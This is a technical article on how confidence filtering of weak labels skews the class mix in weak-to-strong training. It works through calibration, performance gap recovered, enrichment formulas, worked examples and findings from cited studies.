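# Class imbalance caused by confidence filtering of weak labels

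## Weak supervisors, strong students and confidence filtering

Confidence filtering is a way to remove errors from training labels. When an imperfect labeller, usually another machine-learning model, labels a large set of examples, it can also report its confidence in each label. Developers keep the labels above some confidence threshold and discard the rest. Labellers tend to be more confident about some classes than others, so the remaining labels have a different mix of classes from the original data. Filtering can therefore create a class imbalance, in which some classes make up far more of the training data than others, even when the original data was balanced.

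In weak-to-strong training, a model learns from labels supplied by a less capable model. Class imbalance caused by confidence filtering matters here because training only on confident labels is a standard technique.

### Why train a strong model on weaker labels

Developers steer today's language models largely by human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces whatever they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe a case where it would fail, in which an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code and no reviewer can reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) adds that people may also be unable to fully verify proofs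 and plans.

The situation is awkward to study directly. If nobody can check the answers, nobody can measure whether the supervision worked. Burns and colleagues get round this with an analogy: a small model takes the place of the human supervisor, a large model takes the place of the system that exceeds people, and the task is one for which the researchers hold the true answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) rests on the same substitution. The small model is the weak supervisor, the large one is the strong student, and a label from the supervisor is a weak label. (Researchers in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, call it a pseudo-label.)

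Students usually outperform their weak supervisors in practice, even though training pushes them to reproduce the weak labels, mistakes included. With unlimited data, a student that simply fitted those labels would become a perfect copy of its supervisor. Pretraining, the earlier phase in which the large model learned from a vast body of text, may explain how the student does better. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user wanted. If so, the weak labels only have to bring out what it already knows. Theorists are still working out why students outperform their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that most explanations give the student some structural advantage over the supervisor, and asks whether it needs one.

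Burns and colleagues name two weaknesses in the analogy that probably make the laboratory results look too good. Future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may easily imitate human mistakes, whereas the large models in these experiments were not pretrained to imitate small ones. The pretraining text also contains human-level answers to many of the test questions, which makes that knowledge easier to draw out than knowledge no person has ever written down. Class imbalance adds a further problem, because the classes a small language model is unsure about may not be the ones people are unsure about. The direction of a skew in these experiments is therefore weak evidence of its direction under human supervision.

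### The pipeline

A weak-to-strong experiment with a confidence filter runs as follows.

1. Researchers split a labelled data set and fine-tune the small model on the true labels of one part. Burns and colleagues split their language data in half and kept related items, such as questions about the same passage, on the same side of the split.
2. The small model, now the weak supervisor, labels the other part. It has to be a fresh pool, because a model's sureness about items it has trained on is a poor guide to its sureness about new ones.
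3. The researchers discard every weak label whose confidence falls below a threshold, written τ. What is left is the retained set. The step is optional, and the plainest version of the experiment trains on all the weak labels.
4. They fine-tune the large model on the retained set.
5. They test the resulting student on separate items against the true labels. For comparison they also fine-tune a second copy of the large model on true labels, and its score serves as the ceiling.

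The experiment uses true labels for the pool and the test items only for scoring and for the ceiling. The situation it imitates would have no true labels, so a valid filter cannot use them.

Many of these experiments use only yes/no items. Burns and colleagues took 22 language data sets and turned each multiple-choice question into several items of the form "is this answer correct?", with equal numbers of right and wrong candidates. If one class still made up more than 55% of a data set, they randomly dropped items from that class until the two were equal. The true classes are therefore close to balanced, so any large imbalance in the items kept after filtering comes from the supervisor or the filter.

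### Soft labels, hard labels and confidence

A hard label names one class, while a soft label gives a probability for each class, such as 0.83 for yes and 0.17 for no. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their yes/no tasks and hard labels for chess puzzles, where the label was the move the supervisor rated most likely.

Soft and hard labels affect the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, differently. For one item, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, −Σ q_k log p_k, where q_k is the label's probability for class k and p_k is the student's. With the soft label above, the loss is lowest when the student also gives yes a probability of 0.83. With a hard yes, the loss keeps falling as the student's probability for yes approaches 1. Soft labels therefore train the student to match the supervisor's uncertainty, which hard labels discard, so filtering matters more when the labels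 are hard.

There are two main kinds of confidence. The first is the largest class probability in the soft label, which lies between 0.5 and 1 when there are two classes. The second is agreement among repeated answers. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) asked the supervisor each question several times, shuffling the answer choices or having another model paraphrase the question. In their illustration, the five answers are 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, so 5% and 10% each have an agreement of two fifths.

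To decide which questions to keep, they compute the entropy of the answers to each question, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers that give a particular result. Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and highest when they all differ. The example scores 1.05 (in natural logarithms) out of a maximum of 1.61. They set the cut-off at the data set's median entropy and keep the more certain half of the questions.

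Agreement can be measured without access to the supervisor's internals, so it works even for a person, who cannot output a class probability but can answer the same question twice. However, it takes several queries per item, and the scale is coarse. With five answers to a yes/no question, agreement can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so a threshold of 0.9 requires all five answers to match.

### Calibration

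A filter is only as good as the link between confidence and correctness. The strict form of that link is calibration. A supervisor is calibrated if, for every level c, the labels to which it gives confidence c are correct a fraction c of the time:

P(label is correct | confidence = c) = c

If a model is well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 labels it gives with confidence 0.9 should be right. Expected calibration error is a common measure of how far a model falls short of this. To compute it, researchers sort labels into bands of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of labels in its band.

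If the supervisor is calibrated, the accuracy of the retained labels equals their average confidence, which is at least the threshold τ. Without calibration, τ no longer guarantees a minimum accuracy, but filtering can still be useful if confidence ranks labels correctly. For example, a supervisor that is right 80% of the time at confidence 0.99 and 70% of the time at confidence 0.95 is badly overconfident, but keeping its 0.99 labels and dropping its 0.95 labels still removes more errors than dropping the same number of labels at random.

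How well a real supervisor's confidence tracks its accuracy depends on the task. Burns and colleagues found their weak labels typically well calibrated, and in Guo and Yang's four data sets accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose. But Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Trust Functions* that on complex tasks, or on data that differ from the training data, a supervisor may be confident in wrong answers and uncertain about right ones. They instead train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label is correct, and filter on that prediction.

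A supervisor can also be calibrated over all labels together but miscalibrated within each class. Suppose it gives equal numbers of yes and no labels at confidence 0.9, and 85% of the yes labels and 95% of the no labels are correct. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, but it is overconfident in its yes labels and underconfident in its no labels.

### Scoring the student

Accuracy alone does not reveal how much of the student's potential the weak labels brought out. The usual measure, from Burns and colleagues, is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

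PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student no better than its supervisor and 1 for a student that matches a copy trained on true labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), a GPT-2 supervisor reached 64.7% accuracy on yes/no items made from science questions. A much larger Qwen student trained on its labels reached 77.9%, and a copy of the student trained on true labels reached 93.4%. The student gained 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, a PGR of 0.46.

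The PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor, and it is meaningless when the supervisor scores above the ceiling, as happened in some of Guo and Yang's model pairs. When the supervisor scores only slightly below the ceiling, small changes in student accuracy change the PGR a lot. In one of their mathematics experiments the supervisor scored 5.8% and the ceiling was 7.4%, so one extra percentage point of student accuracy would add more than 0.6 to the PGR.

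Similar-looking percentages in other papers may measure something other than PGR. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a "recovery" measured from the strong model's score before any training, whereas PGR is measured from the supervisor's score. In one of their multiple-choice experiments, the supervisor scores 43.1%, the untrained student 65.1%, the student trained on unfiltered weak labels 69.3%, and the student trained on true labels 73.8%. They report a recovery of 48%, whereas the PGR would be 85%.

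### What filtering buys, and what comes with it

Suppose a share α of the retained labels is wrong, and the student disagrees with a share e of the retained labels. The student can be wrong about an item only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so its true error rate on the retained items is at most e + α. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) justifies filtering on the grounds that low-confidence labels are wrong more often, so dropping them lowers α and therefore this limit.

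Filtering can make weak labels much more accurate. In a medical-imaging test in *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), a filter that kept about 51% of a pool of tissue images raised the accuracy of the weak labels from 72.8% to 83.6%. Filtering also takes little extra compute, since the supervisor already produces class probabilities along with its labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues include training on confident weak labels among the baselines that a new method has to beat.

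In the same medical figures, if the retained 51% of labels were 83.6% accurate and the whole pool was 72.8% accurate, then about 62% of the discarded labels were correct. Having fewer weak labels does not always hurt the student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites large studies of distillation (training one model on another's outputs) in which the student's advantage eventually collapsed as the number of labels grew. However, the limit e + α covers only the retained items. On the rest, the student has to generalize to the kinds of item its supervisor was unsure about, and how well it can do that depends on the makeup of the retained set.

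Filtering by confidence changes how often the student sees each class, as well as how accurate the labels are. If the supervisor often reaches 0.9 confidence when it answers yes but rarely when it answers no, a threshold of 0.9 keeps most of the yes labels and few of the no labels, whatever the true share of each class. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because a supervisor can be perfectly calibrated on both classes and still be confident far more often on one. The usual checks on label quality don't detect the imbalance either. For example, if a filter keeps 3,300 yes labels and 900 no labels from a pool of 10,000 items that is truly half yes, 91% of the kept labels can be correct even though 79% of them are yes.

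## Why one confidence threshold changes the class mix

The filter in that example applied the same threshold of 0.9 to every item, yet it kept far more yes labels than no labels. The class mix after filtering can be calculated from two quantities for each class k: m_k, its share of all the weak labels, and a_k, its acceptance rate, which is the fraction of its weak labels that pass the filter.

### The retained share

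In a pool of N items, the supervisor gives the label k to N·m_k of them, and N·m_k·a_k of those labels pass. Adding up the classes, the retained set holds N·Σ_j m_j·a_j labels. Dividing one by the other gives r_k, the share of class k in the retained set:

r_k = m_k·a_k / Σ_j m_j·a_j

The pool size N cancels. The denominator is the overall acceptance rate, the fraction of all weak labels that pass. For two classes the formula becomes simpler still when written as a ratio:

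r_yes / r_no = (m_yes / m_no) × (a_yes / a_no)

The filter multiplies the ratio of yes labels to no labels by the ratio of their acceptance rates. In the example, 60% of yes labels and 20% of no labels pass, so the filter triples the ratio. Acceptance rates of 90% and 30% would produce the same mix but keep 50% more labels. If the two rates are equal, the mix doesn't change, no matter how many labels the filter drops. The amount of data a filter drops is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the class mix.

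The enrichment of class k is r_k/m_k, its share after filtering divided by its share before. By the formula, this equals the class's acceptance rate divided by the overall acceptance rate. In the example, yes labels have an enrichment of 0.60/0.42 = 1.43, and no labels 0.20/0.42 = 0.48. The average enrichment, weighted by m_k, is always 1, so one class can gain share only if another loses it. Computing enrichment requires only the weak labels and their confidences, not the true labels.

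### The example in full

The table follows all 10,000 weak labels through the filter.

| | Labelled yes | Labelled no | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 5,500 | 4,500 | 10,000 |
| Correct | 4,270 (77.6%) | 3,770 (83.8%) | 8,040 (80.4%) |
| Retained at τ = 0.9 | 3,300 | 900 | 4,200 |
| Correct among retained | 2,970 (90.0%) | 855 (95.0%) | 3,825 (91.1%) |
| Discarded | 2,200 | 3,600 | 5,800 |
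| Correct among discarded | 1,300 (59.1%) | 2,915 (81.0%) | 4,215 (72.7%) |
| Acceptance rate, a_k | 60% | 20% | 42% |
| Share of all weak labels, m_k | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| Share of retained labels, r_k | 78.6% | 21.4% | 100% |
| Enrichment, r_k/m_k | 1.43 | 0.48 | 1 |

The filter raises label accuracy from 80.4% to 91.1%, but it also drops 77% of the supervisor's correct no labels, compared with 30% of its correct yes labels.

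Discussions of filtering often confuse three class mixes. The true mix, π_k, is the pool's mix, which here is half "yes". The weak-label mix, m_k, is 55% "yes" because the supervisor labelled 1,230 "no" items as "yes" and 730 "yes" items as "no". The retained mix, r_k, is 78.6% "yes" after filtering. The ratio of "yes" to "no" is 1 in the pool, 1.22 in the weak labels and 3.67 in the retained labels, so the filter causes most of the imbalance and the supervisor's mistakes cause a small part.

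Even the retained mix does not give the true answers of the retained items, since some of the labels are wrong.

| | Yes share by weak label | Yes share by true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Retained | 78.6% | 71.8% |
| Discarded | 37.9% | 34.2% |

If someone corrected every retained label by hand, the set would still be 71.8% yes. Most of the imbalance is therefore real, because the filter mostly kept items whose true answer is yes. The remaining 6.8 points come from wrong labels, since 330 of the retained yes labels are wrong but only 45 of the retained no labels are. A developer without true labels can see that filtering raises the share of yes labels from 55% to 78.6%, but not that it raises the true share from 50% to 71.8%. This makes it hard to decide what mix the training set should have.

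Equal acceptance rates would still have left the labels 55% yes, which is not the true mix. A filter can bring the mix closer to the truth if the supervisor is less sure of the class it overuses. In the example, the supervisor overuses yes and the filter accepts yes labels at a higher rate, and both raise the share of yes labels.

### The mix the supervisor learned from

Acceptance rates differ when the supervisor's confidence runs higher on one class than on another. One cause is the class mix of its own training data. A classifier that has learned its training data well gives an item x the odds

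P(yes | x) / P(no | x) = (s_yes / s_no) × P(x | yes) / P(x | no)

where s_k is the share of class k in the training data. The last fraction is the evidence from the item itself, meaning how many times more typical it is of yes items than of no items. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. After training on equal numbers of each class, the supervisor needs evidence of 9 to 1 to pass the threshold in either direction. After training on two yes items for every no item, it needs evidence of only 4.5 to 1 for a yes label, and 18 to 1 for a no label.

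A supervisor trained on twice as many yes examples as no examples may be perfectly calibrated on new items with the same mix. On a balanced pool, it labels too many items yes and is too confident in those labels, so the threshold keeps a larger fraction of them than of its no labels. Burns and colleagues largely removed this cause of imbalance from their yes/no tasks by balancing the classes before training. A supervisor trained on whatever labelled data was available could still have this problem.

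The mix of labels in a language model's examples can affect its answers even without training. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which each model in the Salamandra family classified the sentiment of a sentence after seeing four labelled examples in its prompt. The models tended to answer with whichever label was in the majority. The effect was weaker in larger models and in models tuned to follow instructions. Because the test did not involve fine-tuning, it is better evidence that the label mix matters than of how much it would affect a fine-tuned supervisor.

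### Answer words and option positions

A language model that gives its label as a word also has a prior bias toward some words. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a sentiment task with the classes "good" and "atrocious". A model leans toward "good" because that word is much more common in its training text. The length of a class name can also shift the probabilities.

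Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, measured such leanings in 12 open models on data sets with equal numbers of each class. The models leaned moderately toward "No" on yes/no questions and strongly toward one of the three options on entailment questions, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their answers were spread more evenly on four-option questions. One Llama model never gave the answer for contradiction on the entailment questions. A class that the supervisor never names has m_k = 0, so it is missing from the retained set at every threshold.

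In Bhatt and Ivanova's most extreme two-class case, a constant preference for one answer word hid the model's ability to tell the classes apart. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model without instruction tuning gave the same answer to about 91% of a balanced set of reading-comprehension questions and was 59.0% accurate. They then took 100 further questions, balanced by class, computed the average log-probability the model gave to each answer word, and subtracted those averages from its scores for the words. Accuracy rose to 87.9%, and the answers became almost evenly split.

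These figures describe the weak-label mix before any filtering. A confidence threshold would probably make the lean larger, because a constant lean toward one class raises that class's count by a larger proportion among very confident labels than among all labels. Suppose the log-odds that a supervisor gives to yes follow a normal curve across the pool, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that a constant lean makes 55% of its labels yes. The yes share is then 62% among labels that pass a threshold of 0.9, and 70% at 0.99. The 10,000-item example starts from the same 55% and reaches 78.6% at 0.9, so under these assumptions a constant lean would explain only part of its skew.

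Fine-tuning on balanced true labels should remove most of a constant lean, because cancelling it lowers the training loss. The lean is a more serious problem for developers who prompt an off-the-shelf model to label a data set, and they cannot easily predict its direction. Bhatt and Ivanova tested their correction on configurations other than the one they had estimated it on, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. Transfers succeeded in 10% of cases between models in the same family, 10% between prompt formats and 22% between data sets. The lean depends on the particular combination of model, prompt and data, so a developer can infer little about one task from a skew found on another.

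In multiple-choice tasks, the classes are often the letters A to D, and the position of an option matters too. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models four times on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, with the right answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. A model with no positional preference would score the same each time. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst position, in percentage points of accuracy on the English questions.

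| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were steadier, and models built for long reasoning showed almost no effect. Weak supervisors are usually small and often answer directly, so they tend to be among the most affected. Examples in the prompt can widen the gap, as they did for the smallest model, which had a 56.9-point gap. Li and colleagues suggest that one reason may be an uneven mix of answer letters among the examples. Gaps were also larger in other languages. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English with step-by-step reasoning and 29.5 points in Arabic.

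This kind of test can't distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first option, because A always comes first. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about its own experiment, in which some models avoided option D. The distinction hardly matters for the class mix of the retained set, since either preference raises the acceptance rate of some letters relative to others.

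How a developer measures confidence matters more. A probability read from a single prompt includes the supervisor's preference for certain option positions. Guo and Yang's method of asking the same question with the options in different orders should expose this preference. A supervisor that always picks the first option will give different answers as the order changes, and the filter will drop the question because the answers disagree. Reordering does not expose a preference for a word such as "acceptable" over "unacceptable", because the word keeps its meaning in any position.

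### Classes that are harder to tell apart

Some classes are harder to recognise, and a well-calibrated supervisor will have lower confidence on them. This skew would remain even without the biases described so far. It depends on how confidence spreads within each class as well as on average accuracy. Suppose a calibrated supervisor labels two classes, each with 80% accuracy. In one class, every label has a confidence of 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 removes the whole class. In the other, half the labels have a confidence of 0.99 and half 0.61, so half pass.

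Difficulty skews the mix of weak labels before filtering. Rahman and Caragea (2025), in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, used the 14-billion-parameter language model Phi-3 to label five text collections whose true classes were balanced. They gave it no examples in the prompt and counted how often it used each label. The last column below shows the error rate of a small classifier that other researchers trained on all the true labels, a rough sign of each task's difficulty.

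| Collection | Commonest label | Rarest label | Ratio | Error with all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 25,545 | 24,144 | 1.06 | 5.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 12,303 | 10,685 | 1.15 | 5.7% |
| Yahoo Answers (question topics) | 63,659 | 31,465 | 2.02 | 24.9% |
| Amazon (star ratings) | 62,213 | 30,759 | 2.02 | 36.4% |
| Yelp (star ratings) | 67,796 | 32,420 | 2.09 | 32.0% |

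The labels stayed close to balanced on the two easy collections, but on the three hard ones the most common label appeared about twice as often as the rarest. Since the true classes were balanced, the difference must come from the model's mistakes. Mistakes skew the mix only when they run more in one direction than the other, for example if the model labels four-star reviews as five-star more often than the reverse.

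Rahman and Caragea kept every label and gave the doubtful ones less weight in training, so their ratios describe m_k without a confidence filter. A filter would multiply each ratio by the ratio of the two classes' acceptance rates. If the most common label were three times as likely to pass as the rarest, a ratio of 2 would become 6. If the rarest label were more likely to pass, the filter would reduce the imbalance. Their figures do not show which would happen.

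*Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski, 2026) measures the effect of confidence filtering on a network's labels for sky photographs. The training set had 10,000 images in seven classes, such as clear sky, cumulus and mixed cloud. The researchers started with an image network trained on everyday photographs and trained only its last layers, using between 1% and 40% of the sky images with their true labels. The network then labelled the remaining images, and the researchers kept the labels with a confidence of at least 0.95. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The same network then trained on its own retained labels, so the experiment has no stronger student, but it uses the same filter as weak-to-strong training.

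Bou Dagher and colleagues had the true labels of all the images and defined enrichment as a true class's share of the retained images divided by its share of the unlabelled pool. This differs slightly from r_k/m_k, which uses the weak labels. In the 10,000-item example, enrichment by true class is 1.44 for yes and 0.56 for no, compared with 1.43 and 0.48 by weak label.

| Sky group | Share of all images | Enrichment, 1% labelled | Enrichment, 10% labelled | Enrichment, 40% labelled |
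|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 21.5% | 2.07 | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| Altocumulus | 7.3% | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| Cumulus | 7.8% | 0.66 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Cumulonimbus | 30.0% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Cirrus | 11.5% | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Stratocumulus | 18.5% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Mixed | 3.5% | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Clear sky was over-represented and mixed cloud under-represented among the retained images at every label budget. With 1% of the images labelled, the filter kept 71.5% of the clear-sky images but only 4.3% of the mixed ones. Clear sky went from about a fifth of the pool to 45% of the retained set. On average, only 15 of the more than 3,400 retained images were mixed cloud.

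Acceptance rates mostly follow how easy the groups are to recognise. With 10% of the images labelled, clear sky had an F1 score of about 0.96 and mixed cloud 0.39. F1 combines how many of a group's images the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. More true labels made the network more accurate and narrowed the gap in acceptance rates from a factor of nearly 17 to about 4.

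The training mix also does not fully explain the results for the sky images. Cumulonimbus was the most common group in the training data, at 30%, but its enrichment was slightly below 1 at every budget. Altocumulus, at 7%, was consistently over-represented. The training mix may still matter between groups that look alike. The network often confused stratocumulus with cumulonimbus, and stratocumulus, the rarer of the two, passed the filter about half as often. This is consistent with the odds formula, but the experiment does not separate this effect from stratocumulus simply being harder to classify.

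### Confidence that is too high on one class and too low on another

Miscalibration can cause unequal acceptance rates between classes that are equally easy to label. Suppose a yes label and a no label each have an 88% chance of being correct. If the supervisor is overconfident in yes labels and underconfident in no labels, it may assign a confidence of 0.92 to the yes and 0.84 to the no. A threshold of 0.9 then keeps the yes and drops the no.

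The 10,000-item example fits this pattern. Every retained yes label had a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 90% of them were right. Unless they all had a confidence of exactly 0.9, the supervisor was overconfident in them. The retained no labels met the same threshold and were right 95% of the time. The 3,600 no labels that the filter discarded were right 81.0% of the time, compared with 77.6% for all of the supervisor's yes labels. Selecting labels by accuracy alone would have kept many of those no labels ahead of some of the yes labels that passed.

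Bou Dagher and colleagues found that the retained labels were much more accurate for some sky groups than for others, even though all had passed the same confidence threshold of 0.95. With 1% of the images labelled, the retained labels had an average confidence of 98.4% and were right 94.6% of the time. Those that named clear sky were right 99% of the time, compared with 73% for stratocumulus and 33% for mixed cloud. The differences shrank as the network was trained on more true labels. With 40% of the images labelled, 97% of the retained mixed-cloud labels were right.

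Overconfidence affected the scarce class here, but the favoured class in the yes/no example. Overconfidence in yes labels lets more of them through, which adds to the imbalance. Overconfidence in mixed-cloud labels lets through a few that would otherwise have failed, so the class looks slightly less scarce than it should, but most of those few labels are wrong. A developer who counted labels per class would notice the scarcity but not the errors.

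If a class is under-represented because it is difficult and the supervisor is right about it less often, keeping more of its labels means accepting more errors. If the supervisor is miscalibrated and merely understates its confidence, keeping more of the class's labels adds few errors. Enrichment alone cannot distinguish these cases. Doing so requires measuring the accuracy of each class's labels at each confidence level, which takes at least a small set of true labels. Separate thresholds for each class, discussed later, have the same problem.

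### Answer forms and easy questions

Open-ended tasks have no fixed list of classes, but a confidence filter can still favour some kinds of answer over others. Suppose confidence is the share of repeated answers that agree, the threshold is 0.7, and a supervisor guesses at random ten times on each question. At least seven of the ten guesses will match on 34% of yes/no questions, 1.4% of four-option questions, and practically none of the questions whose answer could be any whole number up to a hundred. In a pool that mixes these formats, yes/no questions would be over-represented, and their labels would be less reliable than their agreement suggests.

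Class probabilities have a milder version of the same problem. The largest of four class probabilities can be as low as 0.25, while the larger of two is at least 0.5, so a supervisor with little information is much closer to the threshold on the two-class question.

Long answers are less likely to match word for word, even when they are correct. Suppose a supervisor writing an answer a second time has a 95% chance of repeating each successive word. It reproduces a three-word answer exactly 86% of the time and a fifty-word answer 8% of the time, even if the second version of the long answer means the same as the first. A program that counts agreement therefore needs a way to identify equivalent answers. Numbers can be converted to a common format, so that "1/2" and "0.5" count as one answer, but comparing paragraphs requires a judgement about meaning.

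Developers mostly deal with this by voting only on short answers. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) describes majority voting as usable only where a program can easily extract and standardize the answers. To apply it to HotpotQA, a set of questions with free-form answers, the researchers had to count the stretches of text that the answers shared. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) gives scores for ordinary voting on short-answer sets, such as grade-school mathematics and trivia, and marks it as not applicable to long-answer questions. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which trains models to judge answers about images, takes the majority of 16 sampled answers for short-answer tasks but does not use this method for captions.

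None of these works measures acceptance rates by answer form within a single pool, so the size of the skew can only be inferred. Its direction seems fairly safe to predict. Unless the developer measures agreement by meaning, a single agreement filter run over a mixture of tasks will rarely accept long answers, so the retained set will consist mostly of questions with short answers. Format checks add to the skew because they remove outputs from which a program cannot extract an answer.

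Researchers have directly measured how filtering changes the mix of difficulty and subject matter. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, a weak model answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step. The questions came from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. The researchers used the most common answer as the weak label and measured confidence by agreement among the ten answers. As they raised the threshold, the average level of the retained questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66, with a smaller share from levels 4 and 5 and a larger share from levels 1 and 2.

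Filtering also changed the mix of subjects. Counting and probability problems fell from 10.79% of the set to 4.31%, an enrichment of 0.40, and the smaller subjects generally lost the most. The weak model answered probability problems less consistently, so fewer of them passed the threshold. The formula for r_k also applies when k is a subject or difficulty level and m_k is its share of the questions before filtering. Unlike yes and no, these categories are properties of the question, so a developer who has them on record can check the shift without any true answers.

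The supervisor can also be wrong on the hard questions that pass the filter. If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from two families on hard science problems and found that voting over 64 samples was often less accurate than taking a single sample. In its tests, neither the agreement among a few samples nor the entropy of the model's word-by-word predictions could predict which problems were safe to vote on. On problems like these, filtering by agreement can leave few hard questions, many of them with wrong labels.

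## What a student learns from the skewed subset

In the 10,000-item example, the student trains on 4,200 items, 78.6% of them labelled yes. From these it learns what a yes item looks like and, in effect, how common yes items are. The frequency it learns is too high for the pool, which is half yes. How much this affects the student's answers depends on what the filter changed besides the class mix.

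### If the filter changed only the class mix

Suppose first that the filter keeps typical yes items and typical no items, so that only their proportions change. This is label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates it with a pneumonia classifier that a hospital trains in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the classifier flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August but is now more common. The classifier still treats it as rare, so it probably misses some doubtful cases, and the true rate is probably above 5%.

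A filter that accepted labels at random within each class, but at different rates, would have the same effect on the student. As with the supervisor's own training mix, label shift changes the class odds and leaves the evidence from each item alone, so the log-odds of every item move by the same amount:

shift = log(yes:no odds in the retained set) − log(yes:no odds in the pool)

The true answer is yes for 71.8% of the retained items, so the odds of yes are 2.54 to 1. The odds in the pool are 1 to 1, so the log-odds shift by log 2.54, or 0.93. When an item's evidence favours neither class, the student should give yes a probability of 50%, but it gives 71.8%.

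The same shift changes the student's answer on some items but not others. An item whose correct probability of yes is 30% gets 52%, so the student's answer flips from no to yes. An item whose correct probability is 5% gets 12%, so the answer stays no. The answer flips only when the correct probability is between 28.2% and 50%, so the shift causes wrong answers only on doubtful items that the student should have answered no.

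The 71.8% figure is for a student trained on corrected versions of the retained labels. A student trained on the uncorrected weak labels also learns to call some no items yes, because 330 of the retained yes labels are wrong. If those errors are spread evenly across the no items, the student gives the balanced item a 78.6% probability of yes, which matches the yes share of the retained labels.

### What a confidence filter changes instead

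Within each class, a confidence filter keeps the items that the supervisor finds easy and drops the doubtful ones, so the retained "no" items are not typical "no" items. Label shift is therefore at best a partial description of the skew.

*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) distinguishes cases where selection depends on nothing about the example, only its input, only its label, or both. Selection by a threshold on class probabilities depends only on the input, because the supervisor computes both its label and its confidence from the input. Filtering therefore causes covariate shift, meaning that it changes how often each kind of input appears in training but not the weak label or the true answer for a given input.

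Filters based on repeated answers work slightly differently. Suppose a supervisor answers yes to a question 60% of the time, and a developer asks the question five times. The majority answer is yes in 68% of these trials. If the filter requires all five answers to agree, few trials pass, but 88% of those that do carry a yes label. The filter skews the weak labels for that question further toward yes, although the true answer hasn't changed.

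Under pure covariate shift, a student with unlimited data and flexibility would learn the same thing from the retained set as from the whole pool, wherever data remain. Zadrozny demonstrates this with logistic regression, which models the probability of each label given the input. The experiment used 1,000 artificial points along a line, with labels that followed a known curve. Zadrozny then selected points with probability proportional to their position, which left few on the negative side. The fitted curve and the boundary between the classes did not change.

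Zadrozny also tested Adult, a census data set, after making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set. Logistic regression made more errors when trained on the biased sample than on a random one, but the difference shrank as the sample grew. Naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class, got worse as the biased sample grew. The difference stayed about the same for a support vector machine that tolerates some misclassified training items.

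The guarantee for logistic regression requires every kind of input to have some chance of selection, and a hard threshold violates this condition. In the example, the 5,800 items with confidence below 0.9 (58% of the pool) had no chance of selection, so the student has to extrapolate to them from the other 4,200. The guarantee doesn't cover those items, even for an ideal student.

### Why real students absorb the skew anyway

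A student with limited capacity can't fit every region of the data separately, so it fits the common regions best. In *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*, Fan, Davidson and colleagues argue that whether selecting training items by their inputs biases a learner depends on the data set as well as the method. Logistic regression avoids the bias only if it can represent the true relationship. Otherwise, its best fit depends on which regions the training items come from.

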